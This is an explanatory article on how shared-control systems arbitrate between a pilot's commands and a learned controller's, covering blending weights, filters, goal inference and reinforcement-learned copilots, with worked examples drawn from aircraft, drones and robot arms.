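# Arbitration between pilot inputs and learned controllers in shared control

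## What has to be decided when a pilot and a learned controller command the same aircraft?

In shared control, which robotics papers often call shared autonomy, a human and a machine act on the same task at the same time. When a pilot and an automatic controller both fly an aircraft, each sends commands, but the elevator can only be in one position at a time. There must therefore always be a rule that turns the two commands into one, and this rule is called arbitration. It can be as simple as a switch on the panel or as complex as an optimisation that runs many times a second.

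Autopilots raised this question decades ago, but learned controllers are newer. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train from data or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Such controllers now fly full-size fighters. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the standard fleet with a pilot in the cockpit. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reported, based on the Swedish manufacturer's press material, that one of Saab's agents had controlled a Gripen E in long-range air combat scenarios.

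In the F-16, though, the pilot hands over all control by flipping a switch. Evidence on finer mixtures of human and learned commands comes mostly from drones, simulators and robot arms. The 2024 flight tests that mixed commands aboard a full-size jet combined the pilot's inputs with a fixed manoeuvre rather than a learned controller's commands. So for every result, it matters what kind of controller shared command with the human.

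### From the stick to the surfaces

*Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the surfaces that turn an aeroplane about its three axes. Ailerons on the wings control roll, the elevator on the tail controls pitch, and the rudder controls yaw. The throttle sets engine power. In a small aircraft, rods, cables and pulleys connect the stick to the surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick instead sends an electrical signal to a computer, which moves the surfaces, and the resistance the pilot feels in the stick is artificial.

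That computer is the natural place for arbitration. On the Airbus A330, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, five flight control computers take in the sidestick and pedal signals along with speed, altitude, attitude and other data, and send deflection signals to the control surface actuators. Autopilot commands enter the same computers by the same route. A second controller on a fly-by-wire aircraft can therefore send its commands to a computer, whereas on an aircraft with cables it would have to pull on the cables.

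What the number means depends on the level at which it is given:

- surface deflection ("elevator five degrees up");
- rotation rate ("pitch up at three degrees per second");
- load factor, which is lift divided by weight and which pilots count in g ("pull 2 g");
- flight path ("climb to 20,000 feet on this heading").

Each level needs software or a human to translate its commands into those of the level below. The level at which a stick movement acts can change in flight. In the Airbus computers' normal mode, a given stick deflection commands the same load factor at any speed. After certain failures, the computers switch to a mode called Direct Law, in which the same deflection moves the control surface directly.

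Two commands can be combined only at the same level, and the exchange rate between levels is not fixed. In a standard simplified model of flight, with wings level and the nose near the horizon, the pitch rate is

$$\dot\theta \approx \frac{g}{V}\,(N - 1)$$

where $g$ is gravitational acceleration, $V$ the airspeed and $N$ the load factor. A 2 g pull at 200 metres per second raises the nose at about 2.8 degrees per second. At half that speed the same pull raises it at 5.6. Averaging "2 g" with "three degrees per second" therefore means nothing until someone has converted one into the other at the current airspeed.

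*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes blending pilot and machine commands on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used as a flying testbed. The pilot's stick and the safety system, Guardrails, both commanded roll rate, so those commands needed no conversion. For pitch, the stick commanded pitch rate while Guardrails worked in load factor. Software converted the pilot's pitch rate to a load factor and blended it with the one from Guardrails. Another module converted the result back to a pitch rate, and the lower layers of the flight control system worked out the surface deflections.

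A neural network's commands may also need conversion. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the same jet in which a trained network commanded power lever, roll rate and load factor. Software converted these commands into acceleration and angular velocity, a safety module altered those values, and the software converted the results back before the simulated aircraft tracked them.

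*A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts learned drone controllers by whether they command velocity, total thrust plus body rates (how fast the drone turns about each axis), or the thrust of each rotor. Professional human pilots prefer total thrust plus body rates. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) also uses these commands, because a controller trained in simulation transfers to a real drone more easily with them than with commands to individual motors. This is convenient for shared control, since the pilot's stick and the network then produce the same kind of command. The units can still differ. The network in the 2026 paper output a thrust, but the flight controller accepted a throttle setting between 0 and 1, and the relation between the two shifted with battery voltage and had to be calibrated for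 each drone.

### What a learned controller is

A learned controller, or policy, maps observations of airspeed, attitude and position to commands for roll rate and load factor. Engineers have two main ways to obtain one.

Imitation learning trains a network to match examples of good control, each pairing a situation with the command an expert gave in it. The expert can be an algorithm. In *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a trajectory optimiser to compute pick-and-place movements for a simulated robot arm from random starting positions, then trained a network to copy them. On its own, the network finished the task in 95% of randomly arranged scenes.

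In reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trying commands rather than copying examples. A reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring commands more likely. Training is done in simulation because it takes a great deal of practice. According to Kolibowski, Saab's training process runs to millions of simulated flight hours.

Either way, training shapes the network's output only in situations similar to those in the training data. In other situations the network still produces a command, with no guarantee that it is sensible. Simulators never match real flight exactly, so a network trained in one will face some unfamiliar conditions on its first real flight. After early flights of AI agents on the X-62A, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results, which the programme's manager said were to be expected.

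In shared control, the pilot can also take the aircraft outside the controller's training data. A controller that flies alone mostly visits states that its own commands lead to, but a pilot who shares the controls can take the aircraft into states the controller would never have reached and then need help there. Oh and colleagues trained their network to give an action at any position of the robot arm because a user's inputs would keep moving the arm off the network's own path. That is feasible for a robot hand on a two-dimensional workspace, but a fighter has many more states to cover, and the interesting ones are often those where nobody wants to collect data.

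### One formula for dividing authority

With both commands at the same level, the simplest general way to write arbitration is

applied command = (1 − λ) × pilot command + λ × machine command

The machine's share, λ, runs from 0 (pilot alone) to 1 (machine alone). If the pilot commands 3 g, the machine commands 1 g and λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives the weighted sum, 2.5 g. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) made this kind of blending central to robotics work on shared control. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), a review of assistive robotics, uses the same weighted sum and describes arbitration as deciding "who controls what and when".

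Rearranging the formula makes λ easier to read:

$$u = u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,(u_{\text{machine}} - u_{\text{pilot}})$$

The learned controller shifts the pilot's command by λ, its share of authority, times the difference between their inputs. When the inputs match, λ has no effect, so the pilot can fly for minutes without noticing a controller that has a large share.

λ can vary. A designer can make it depend on the machine's confidence about the pilot's goal or on the distance from a limit, and most of the design effort goes into that function. If the function returns only 0 or 1, the result is switching. Oh and colleagues describe switching as blending with a step function, and *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) also treats it as a special case of blending. The manual switch in DARPA's F-16 sets λ to 0 or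 1. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots on the X-62A could independently disengage the AI, which amounts to forcing λ to 0, but never had to during the dogfights.

The formula requires commands that can be added. Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that if a human commands "up" and the machine commands "right" from a fixed menu of moves, no move lies between them. They blend probabilities instead, so that the weight sets how likely each move is. Blending can also fail when the commands can be added, because the average of two good commands can be a bad one.

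Authority can also be divided by axis, with a separate λ for each. The pilot might keep the throttle (λ = 0) while the machine controls pitch (λ = 1). *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes giving each direction of motion its own arbitration value as a hand-coded approach for designers who know the task well. With a robot arm, a person might position the hand while the machine controls its orientation or grip. Guardrails divided authority in a similar way, acting on roll and load factor but not on airspeed.

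An aircraft's axes are never fully independent. Raising the nose slows the aircraft unless someone adds power. According to the FAA chapter, a steeper turn needs more back pressure on the elevator, because the tilted wings must make more lift to hold the aircraft up. So when a pilot controls only roll, whoever controls pitch must adjust to the pilot's turns.

### The main designs

Five families of design recur. They differ less in their mathematics than in who acts when nothing unusual is happening.

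| Family | What it does | Who acts by default | What the pilot notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Averages the two commands with weight λ | Both, continuously | The aircraft answers the stick more weakly, or in a slightly different direction |
| Correct | A learned copilot reads the pilot's input and issues a command near it | The copilot, following the pilot's lead | Smoother flying, and now and then an input that has no effect |
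| Take over | Gives the machine full authority when a trigger fires | The pilot | An abrupt loss of control, and later its return |
| Filter | Passes safe commands and alters unsafe ones | The pilot | Nothing until near a limit, then a stick that does less than usual |
| Push on the stick | Applies force to the pilot's own stick | Both, through one stick | A force to give way to or resist |

In a "blend", the pilot and the machine each produce a command and the rule mixes them. To "correct", a copilot (here a learned controller, not the other pilot) first receives the pilot's input, then computes its own command using that input. Robotics researchers call this kind of correction indirect blending.

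The Boeing 777 pushes on the pilot's controls without using a learned controller. According to SKYbrary, actuators increase the back pressure as the pilot approaches the edge of the flight envelope, but the pilot can still push through it. The Airbus normal mode is closer to a filter, because full stick deflection will not take the aircraft past 67 degrees of bank.

Real systems often belong to more than one family. Guardrails uses the blending formula, but λ stays near zero until the aircraft approaches a limit, so the pilot experiences it as a filter. Singletary and colleagues contrast it with older safety systems that take all authority from the pilot and fly a set escape manoeuvre.

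### Why no rule settles it

A pilot who pulls back on the stick may want to climb, slow down, tighten a turn or avoid a bird. The most helpful machine command is different in each case, and the stick position reveals very little about which one the pilot intends, so the machine has to guess. Farhadi and colleagues describe methods that keep a probability for each possible goal and update it as inputs arrive. They also describe methods that train a network to infer intention directly, which struggle with intentions absent from their training data. A wrong guess does more harm as λ increases. Oh and colleagues note that the user often loses authority when a system is confident about the user's goal, and that the user "fights" the assistance when it runs against the user's wishes.

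When the pilot is remote, the machine's information may also be out of date. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) studied a drone on a collision course whose link to its pilot had a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. The onboard system, which was not a learned controller, had to decide how long it could safely wait for an instruction and what to do with one meant for an earlier situation. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the scheme raised the use of pilot commands by 15.81% over an onboard system acting alone, with no near mid-air collisions. The pilots were also simulated, so the result is little evidence of how people would behave.

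The pilot, in turn, may struggle to predict the controller. A pilot can learn what a fixed manoeuvre will do, such as a level turn away from a boundary, but a neural network's behaviour can't be described so simply, and its response to an unfamiliar situation may surprise even the people who trained it. The 777's autopilot moves the cockpit controls as it flies so that the pilots can see and feel its commands. This helps them follow what it is doing now, but is less help in predicting what it will do next. Farhadi and colleagues warn that opaque systems that often override their users erode trust. People also value control for its own sake. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some users preferred to keep control even when the task then took longer.

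The pilot and the machine also react to each other. Suppose the pilot wants 3 g, the machine commands 1 g, and the machine's share of the command, λ, is 0.5. The aircraft delivers less than 3 g, so the pilot pulls harder and must command 5 g to get 3. At λ = 0.8, the pilot must command 11 g. If the machine also infers the pilot's goal from the stick, it bases that inference on a demand exaggerated by its own share of the command. Dragan and Srinivasa listed this closed loop between prediction and user behaviour among the open challenges in 2013. Because of this loop, a designer cannot tune λ on recordings of pilots flying alone and expect the same behaviour once the machine joins in.

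Some recent work models the human's reaction directly. *Flip Co-op* (2025) treats human and machine as two decision-makers in a cooperative game over who holds authority. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) adds an estimate of how likely the human is to override, updates it from observed overrides, and derives when intervening is worthwhile. Its switching rule achieved a lower cost than either human or machine alone on a drone altitude task. Holding altitude is about the easiest case, because it involves one axis and little doubt about what the pilot wants.

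## How does a weighted average of the two commands work, and when does it fail?

To average the two commands, a system must find a useful machine command and a value for λ while the pilot is already moving the stick. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), a conference paper that preceded their 2013 article, describes the usual method. Software guesses the user's goal, computes the command that would take the robot there, and sets λ according to its confidence in the guess. Dragan and Srinivasa called this method policy blending and developed it on a robot arm.

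### From a guess to a weight

The crudest guess is the goal nearest to the robot's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa called this "amnesic" prediction, since it ignores where the user came from. Their better method scores each possible goal $G$ by the detour the user would be making if $G$ were the target:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\left[-\left(C_{\text{so far}} + C_{\text{left}}(G) - C_{\text{direct}}(G)\right)\right]$$

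$C_{\text{so far}}$ is the cost of the path already travelled, $C_{\text{left}}$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching $G$ from the current position, and $C_{\text{direct}}$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching $G$ from the start. For example, suppose a drone pilot is choosing between two landing pads, and cost is distance in kilometres. The drone has flown 5 km. Pad A is now 6 km away and was 10 km from the start, so going there means a detour of 1 km. Pad B is 8 km away and was 9 km from the start, so going there means a detour of 4 km. If the pads were equally likely beforehand, the formula gives pad A a probability of about 95%.

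The software then plans a path to the most likely goal and uses the next step along that path as the machine's command. λ depends on confidence, which can be the probability just computed. In their experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa instead based confidence on distance. It was zero beyond some distance $D$ from the predicted goal and rose steadily to 1 as the hand approached it. They compared two functions for turning confidence into λ. The "timid" one raised λ gradually and capped it below 1, while the "aggressive" one gave the machine control once confidence passed a threshold.

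Eight students steered the arm towards one of two objects with both functions, on easy and hard reaches, with the machine's guess deliberately set to be right or wrong. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added 30. The timid function was significantly better when the guess was wrong, but every user was faster with the aggressive one on hard reaches when the guess was right. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive function saves time overall only if the machine is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure is rough because it comes from only eight people. It also counts only the time lost in reaching a bottle, so the tolerable error rate for an aircraft near the ground would presumably be far lower.

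The study also showed that λ affects how users behave. People moved less precisely under the aggressive function, which made their goals harder to predict. Some followed the robot's motion without realising they no longer controlled it.

### Other ways to choose λ

Confidence can also fall as the machine nears the goal. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) describes a robot arm inserting a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft factories. The machine had the correct target hole but only an approximate position for it. The paper sets λ to 1 minus the probability of failure. If the position error follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, λ is about 0.98 when the peg is 2σ from the expected hole, 0.84 at 1σ and 0.5 on arrival. Moving closer to an object helps identify which object the user meant, but it doesn't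 correct errors in the machine's map, which matter most at contact. When an aircraft approaches a runway, the controller can have both an inaccurate map and uncertainty about the pilot's intent.

This scheme tolerated position errors more than five times as large as the machine could handle alone. λ flickered near the hole when the two commands were far apart, until Owan and colleagues smoothed it with a filter. Their extension to several independent kinds of failure looks doubtful, however, because it multiplies the failure probabilities together, which gives the chance that all the failures happen at once. If two failures each have a probability of 0.5, λ is 0.75, though the chance of avoiding both is only 0.25.

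Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes schemes that set the weights from an estimate of manipulation performance, or from contact force, speed and distance to obstacles. None of these measures shows what the person intends, so the schemes can make the controller work against the person.

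The weighted average can also fail if the software computes λ from quantities measured along a path that the machine is already influencing. An unsafe machine command then distorts the numbers that should limit it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) identifies this weakness in shared-control arbitration.

Agreement between the commands is cheap to measure, because it requires no guess about the goal. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, a system for steering robot arms, used the angle θ between the human's and the machine's commands:

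$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

λ is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposed. This suits a person correcting a faulty machine. It suits a pilot who has misjudged the situation much less, because the machine loses its influence exactly when it disagrees.

The rule can also cause sudden jumps on a single axis such as roll, where θ can only be 0 or 180 degrees. If the pilot commands a right roll at 20 degrees per second and the machine commands one at 1 degree per second, the aircraft rolls right at about 1. If the machine's command changes to 1 degree per second left, the aircraft rolls right at almost 20. Zhou and colleagues computed θ over six axes together, which makes such jumps less likely.

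### Learning the arbitration function

Hand-written functions tend to give too little or too much assistance, so Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2019), in *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation*, trained a network to choose λ. Users steered a simulated gripper in two dimensions. The user always set the speed, and the machine could only turn the direction of travel, by a fraction λ of the angle between the user's direction and its own.

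The true goal was known after each attempt, so software could work out the best direction at every moment and the λ whose blended command would have come closest to it. The network learned to predict that λ from the gripper's state, the goal scores and the user's command. People steer differently once λ changes, so the researchers collected new runs with each trained network, added them to the data and trained again.

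A preliminary experiment, in which eight people used a hand-written function, had shown the need for a learned one. The goal predictor had been trained on scenes without obstacles, so it made wrong predictions when people took curved paths around them. Users had to "fight" the controller and did slightly worse than with no help. Five people tried the learned versions in scenes without obstacles. These versions improved with more training data and outperformed unassisted control, but they only matched the hand-written function.

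Two years later, the same team designed a system that does not try to guess the pilot's intention at the hardest moments. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021), the software computes a separate command for each possible goal, represents each command as a hump-shaped probability distribution over directions, and adds the distributions together. A single peak in the sum means that every plausible goal calls for much the same movement, or that one goal dominates. Several peaks mark a decision point, such as an obstacle that can be passed on either side.

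The arbitration network learned by reinforcement, gaining 10 points for reaching the goal and losing 10 for a collision. It also received a penalty for straying from the human's command at decision points and from the machine's command everywhere else. A simulated user who headed straight for the goal succeeded in 13 of 15 runs with the network's help and collided in 2, compared with 11 successes and 7 collisions without it. A simulated user who made random errors succeeded in 14 of 15 runs with or without help. The tests involved no real people, so it is unknown whether people would notice that they had been given the decision.

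### Two safe commands and one collision

Decision points matter so much because of a flaw in averaging itself. A tower stands straight ahead of an aircraft. The pilot rolls right at 20 degrees per second to pass it on that side. The machine has planned a route round the left and commands 20 degrees per second that way. With λ = 0.5, the aircraft receives

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-20) = 0$$

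It keeps its wings level and hits the tower, though either command alone would have cleared it.

Averaging is safe only if every command between two safe commands is also safe. An obstacle that can be passed on either side breaks this condition, because the commands in between lead into it. Averaging directions, as Oh and colleagues did in 2019, has the same problem, because halfway between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right is straight ahead. The problem also arises when the machine's command comes from a fixed backup manoeuvre, or when the pilot and the machine push against each other on one stick.

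Setting λ to 0.25, which gives the controller a quarter of the authority, does not help much. The aircraft rolls right at 10 degrees per second. In the simplest model of a level turn, sideways acceleration is $g\tan\phi$, where $\phi$ is the bank angle. Under this model, a pilot flying alone who rolls at 20 degrees per second and stops at 60 degrees of bank moves the aircraft about 46 metres off its original line in four seconds. With λ at 0.25, the aircraft moves only about 19 metres in the same time.

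Dragan and Srinivasa studied this kind of deadlock in 2012. If the machine's command is $k$ times the size of the user's and directly opposed to it, the two cancel at λ = 1/(k + 1). The tower example is the case k = 1. They proved that the user can always escape with some other input, unless the machine opposes every input with exactly the cancelling weight. This is reassuring for a robot arm, which stays still while the user tries again.

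Designers can also keep λ away from the value at which the two commands cancel. The boat in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) guarantees the human at least half the authority in a blend and ramps that share up to full override. The ramp matters because equal and opposite commands would cancel if the human's share stayed at half.

### Trautman's objection

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the problem to information that averaging discards. The machine's planner may have found both routes round the tower and rated them almost equally good, but only the top-rated one reaches the averaging step. If the pilot chooses the other route, that looks like a disagreement. No value of λ fixes this, because a value near one half is unsafe, a high value overrides the pilot's safe choice, and a low value leaves the pilot without help.

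He proposed keeping all the options and combining probabilities instead of commands. Leaving out the terms for other moving obstacles, his joint model is

$$p(h, r \mid \text{data}) \propto \psi(h, r)\; p(h \mid \text{pilot's inputs})\; p(r \mid \text{sensors})$$

Here $h$ is the path the pilot intends and $r$ is the path the vehicle takes. The function $\psi(h,r) = \exp[-(h-r)^2/2\gamma]$ is largest when the two paths match, and it falls more slowly as they diverge if $\gamma$ is larger. The system finds the most probable pair of paths and follows $r$.

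In a made-up example at the tower, the planner gives 60% to rolling left at 20 degrees per second and 40% to rolling right at 20, each with a standard deviation of 3, and γ is 100. The pilot's stick commands 20 to the right. Multiplying the terms cuts the left route's share from 60% to about 0.1%, so the aircraft rolls right at 20, an option the planner had given less weight but already rated as safe.

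Trautman also proved that ordinary blending is a special case. If the planner has just one option, with variance σ², the model reduces to a weighted average with

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \sigma^2}$$

With the tower numbers and only the left route, λ would be 0.92, and the aircraft would roll left at about 17 degrees per second, overriding the pilot's safe choice.

He also objected to systems that infer a goal from the pilot's input, plan for that goal, and then average the plan with the same input. He argued that these systems use the input as evidence twice, and that there is no principled way to set λ to compensate.

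The proposal needs a probability for every path the pilot might intend, and a poor model of the pilot would give precise but unreliable answers. Trautman ran no experiments to test the proposal.

### The case for plain averaging

The best defence of blending comes from his own proof, which shows that the average is optimal under his model when the pilot and the machine each have a single plan. This is the case for much of a flight, when both are following the same route to the same runway. Averaging also needs only the two commands and the weight λ, and if λ changes slowly, a pilot can learn how the aircraft will respond.

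Some evidence suggests that people like blending. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which users preferred it to a method that chose actions by their expected cost over all possible goals, even though blending performed worse. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) reports that, in a study of 14 people, blending prevented collisions in two environments unfamiliar to both human and machine, without a complete transfer of control.

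Blending remains common. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found blending in 32. Only 11 of the 195 concerned uncrewed aircraft. Across all reviewed papers with more than two participants, the median number of participants was 10.

Another option is to combine the human and machine inputs earlier, before there is a motor command. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes a wheelchair that blends them when it selects the next local goal, so the motors receive a command to move toward a single goal. This helps with the tower only if the selection step rejects a goal inside it.

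### Tests with large pretrained policies

In 2026, three teams tested blending with policies not designed for shared control. SAPS and *Assistron* used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Such a network often has several plausible movements for one scene, and Trautman's argument applies in those cases.

In SAPS, 14 able-bodied people used a gamepad to steer an arm in two simulated tasks, such as putting cups on plates. Thirteen of them also completed the real-arm part of the study, which had two tasks, such as taking a pen out of a cup. Each person tried every method three times per task without being told which was active. Under all three sharing rules, λ returned to 1 whenever the person stopped steering. Zhou and colleagues call one rule "takeover", but it is an override because control passes to the human.

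| Method | λ while the person steers | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | no person involved | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 0 | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.002 to 0.998 | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Override | 0 | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend succeeded no more often than the person alone, and it did not reduce reported workload. Zhou and colleagues think the workload stayed high because one task required sustained movement directly against the policy, a tabletop version of the tower problem. The same conflict may also have lowered the success rate, though they do not say so. On the real arm, the rule that never averages the commands gave the best result. But they compared each rule only with unassisted control, so the order among the three rules is uncertain. Much of the benefit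 seems to come from letting the policy work alone and letting the person interrupt, since people steered for less than half the time under every sharing rule.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu et al., 2026) tests a version of Trautman's idea. Its policy generates each movement by refining random noise in small steps. The system treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the person wants, and nudges every refinement step towards it. The resulting movement should be plausible under the policy and also fit the joystick command. A setting for the uncertainty of the person's command serves the same purpose as λ. The smaller it is, the more closely the arm follows the person.

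Seventeen novices used the full system to rearrange a table in five steps, including opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the steps, compared with 96.3% using the joystick alone and 13.7% using only spoken instructions to the policy. The system saved effort but did not improve on the joystick's completion rate. People gave active input 56.5% of the time, but they trusted the system less than the joystick alone.

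A smaller comparison tested Song and colleagues' method against linear blending and the joystick alone for putting a toy grape in a drawer. The arm took significantly shorter paths with their method than with either alternative. It was also significantly faster than with the joystick alone, but they report no significant gain in time over linear blending. They attribute the longer paths to moments when the policy had several options and its choice conflicted with the user's. That fits Trautman's argument, but the experiment covered only one task and did not isolate those moments. Song and colleagues also warn that conflict can return when a person wants a movement that the policy would never produce.

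*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses blending to make better training data. In the standard method, a person watches a policy work and takes full control when it makes a mistake, and the corrections become new training examples. In *BlenDAgger*, the arm instead executes a blend of both commands, and the policy learns from the blend. λ rises with the agreement between the commands and with the policy's familiarity with the scene, and it falls as the person pushes harder. With perfect agreement and familiarity, λ is about 0.96 for a push at 10% of full input, 0.25 at half and almost zero at full, so a firm push always overrides the policy.

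After five rounds of corrections from two of the researchers, the policy trained with blending, working alone, stowed a can in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for the standard method. For scooping almonds, the success rates were 50% and 15%. Each rate is based on 20 attempts. When 14 novices supplied the corrections, they finished faster with blending but reported no clear difference in workload, and the policies improved less.

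The team also measured how quickly a simulated arm responded to a correction. With λ fixed at 0.5, the arm's movement took a median of 1.15 seconds to come within 20% of the direction and speed the person commanded. With the adaptive λ, it took 0.20 seconds, close to the 0.15 seconds under full human control.

### What would differ in an aircraft

All three teams worked with robot arms. When the two commands cancel, an arm stops and the user loses some time. Zhou and colleagues note that a user whose arm has started round the wrong side of an obstacle can drive it back the way it came. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop or back up. At 100 metres per second, it covers 115 metres during the fixed blend's response time and 20 metres during the adaptive blend's. The real delays in an aircraft would be different, but a delay that only annoys the user of a robot arm could leave a pilot with no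 room to manoeuvre.

SAPS gives the policy full authority when the human input drops to almost nothing. But on a jet whose stick commands roll rate, a centred stick is a command to hold the present bank. Under the SAPS rule, the learned controller would take over whenever the pilot was content with the current path.

A hovering drone behaves more like the robot arm, but only if the pilot and the controller both command velocity. If they command body rates, as many learned drone controllers do, commands that cancel out only stop the drone from rotating. It stays tilted, so it keeps accelerating in that direction, towards any obstacle there.

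## How does a learned copilot correct a pilot whose goal it does not know?

When λ depends on confidence, the machine gives little help until it is confident about the pilot's goal, which may not happen until late in the task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people steered a fork on a robot arm over one of three bites of food, and blending software did not help until its confidence reached a threshold. The software took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that threshold and helped for only 31% of the time.

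Software can look for a command that is useful whichever goal the pilot has. A learned copilot doesn't need a list of possible goals, because it can find out through practice which commands turn out well.

### Helping before the goal is clear

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for decisions that depend on something hidden, in this case the pilot's goal. The software continually updates the probability of each possible goal and looks for the command with the lowest expected total penalty from now until arrival.

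An exact solution takes too long to compute when positions and commands vary continuously. Hindsight optimisation gets an approximate one quickly by pretending that the goal will become known one step later. The expected cost of a machine command $a$ is then an average over the goals:

$$\bar C(a) = \sum_g P(g)\,C_g(a)$$

$C_g(a)$ is the lowest total cost of reaching goal $g$ if the machine does $a$ now, given the pilot's current input.

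Suppose a drone is approaching two landing pads, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. Flying straight for now has a penalty of 10 whichever pad the pilot wants. Turning left has a penalty of 9 if the pilot wants the left pad and 13 if the pilot wants the right one, and these values are reversed for turning right. If both pads are equally likely, the average penalty is 10 for flying straight and 11 for either turn, so the copilot helps the drone forward. It prefers turning left only when the probability that the pilot wants the left pad exceeds 75%. A blend whose λ rises with confidence would have contributed nothing at the start, when both pads were equally likely.

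The formula also avoids the collision in the tower example, because it averages costs rather than commands and flying into the tower has a high cost for every goal. But this requires the costs to include collisions, and in the robot-arm experiments they depended only on the distance to the target.

The method requires engineers to list the possible goals in advance and supply a model of how a person would steer towards each one. It also assumes that the pilot keeps the same goal throughout and steers as if the machine were not helping. The software never makes a manoeuvre just to find out what the pilot wants, because it plans as if the goal will soon be known anyway.

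Javdani and colleagues fixed one problem with earlier goal prediction. The detour formula in Dragan and Srinivasa's work judges a goal by the path so far, which the machine has helped to shape. If the machine steers towards pad A and then treats the resulting path as evidence for pad A, its own steering raises its estimate that the pilot wants pad A. The 2017 version avoids this by updating its probabilities from the pilot's inputs alone.

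Ten people used both hindsight optimisation and blending to grasp objects with a robot arm. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joystick less, but they felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though the difference was not statistically significant. One complained that the arm seemed to have "a mind of its own". On the harder feeding task, users preferred hindsight optimisation.

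Some participants in the grasping study who liked the method changed how they steered. They let the arm cover most of the distance on its own and only nudged it slightly towards the right object. This violates the assumption that people steer as if they had no assistance.

### Choosing the nearest command that is good enough

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a copilot that is trained without a list of goals, a model of the pilot or a model of the vehicle. The copilot learns a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

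The situation $s$ includes the pilot's current input alongside the vehicle's position, speed and tilt, and the network treats that input like any other sensor reading. If pilots who push right are usually rewarded for landing on the right, the network can learn that connection without representing a goal.

The reward has two parts. One is the same for every goal and penalises things like speed and tilt. The other is feedback from the user, which can be as simple as marking each attempt as a success or a failure. In training, the network adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action. It does this only between flights, because updating after every step can make the controls lag.

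The copilot could simply take the action with the highest value. But people steer by watching what their inputs do, and a copilot that keeps ignoring them makes those inputs less informative. So it takes the action closest to the pilot's among those that are good enough. To decide what is good enough, it first subtracts the value of the worst action:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

An action passes if

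$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\max_{a'} Q'(s,a')$$

Here α is the pilot tolerance. Closeness is the number of parts of the action that match the pilot's.

In this example, a spacecraft is drifting right and falling too fast. It can steer left, right or not at all, with its main engine on or off. The pilot asks for "right" with the engine off. The values below are made up for illustration.

| Action | Q' | Parts that match the pilot's input |
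|---|---|---|
| Left + engine | 10 | 0 |
| No turn + engine | 7 | 0 |
| Right + engine | 5 | 1 |
| Left | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 2 |

At α = 0, an action needs a Q' of 10 to pass. Only "left + engine" does, so the copilot steers left and fires the engine, although the pilot asked to go right with the engine off. At α = 0.6, the threshold drops to 4 and three actions pass. "Right + engine" is the closest to the pilot's input, so the spacecraft goes right while the engine slows its fall. At α = 1, every action passes, so the copilot executes the pilot's choice, "right".

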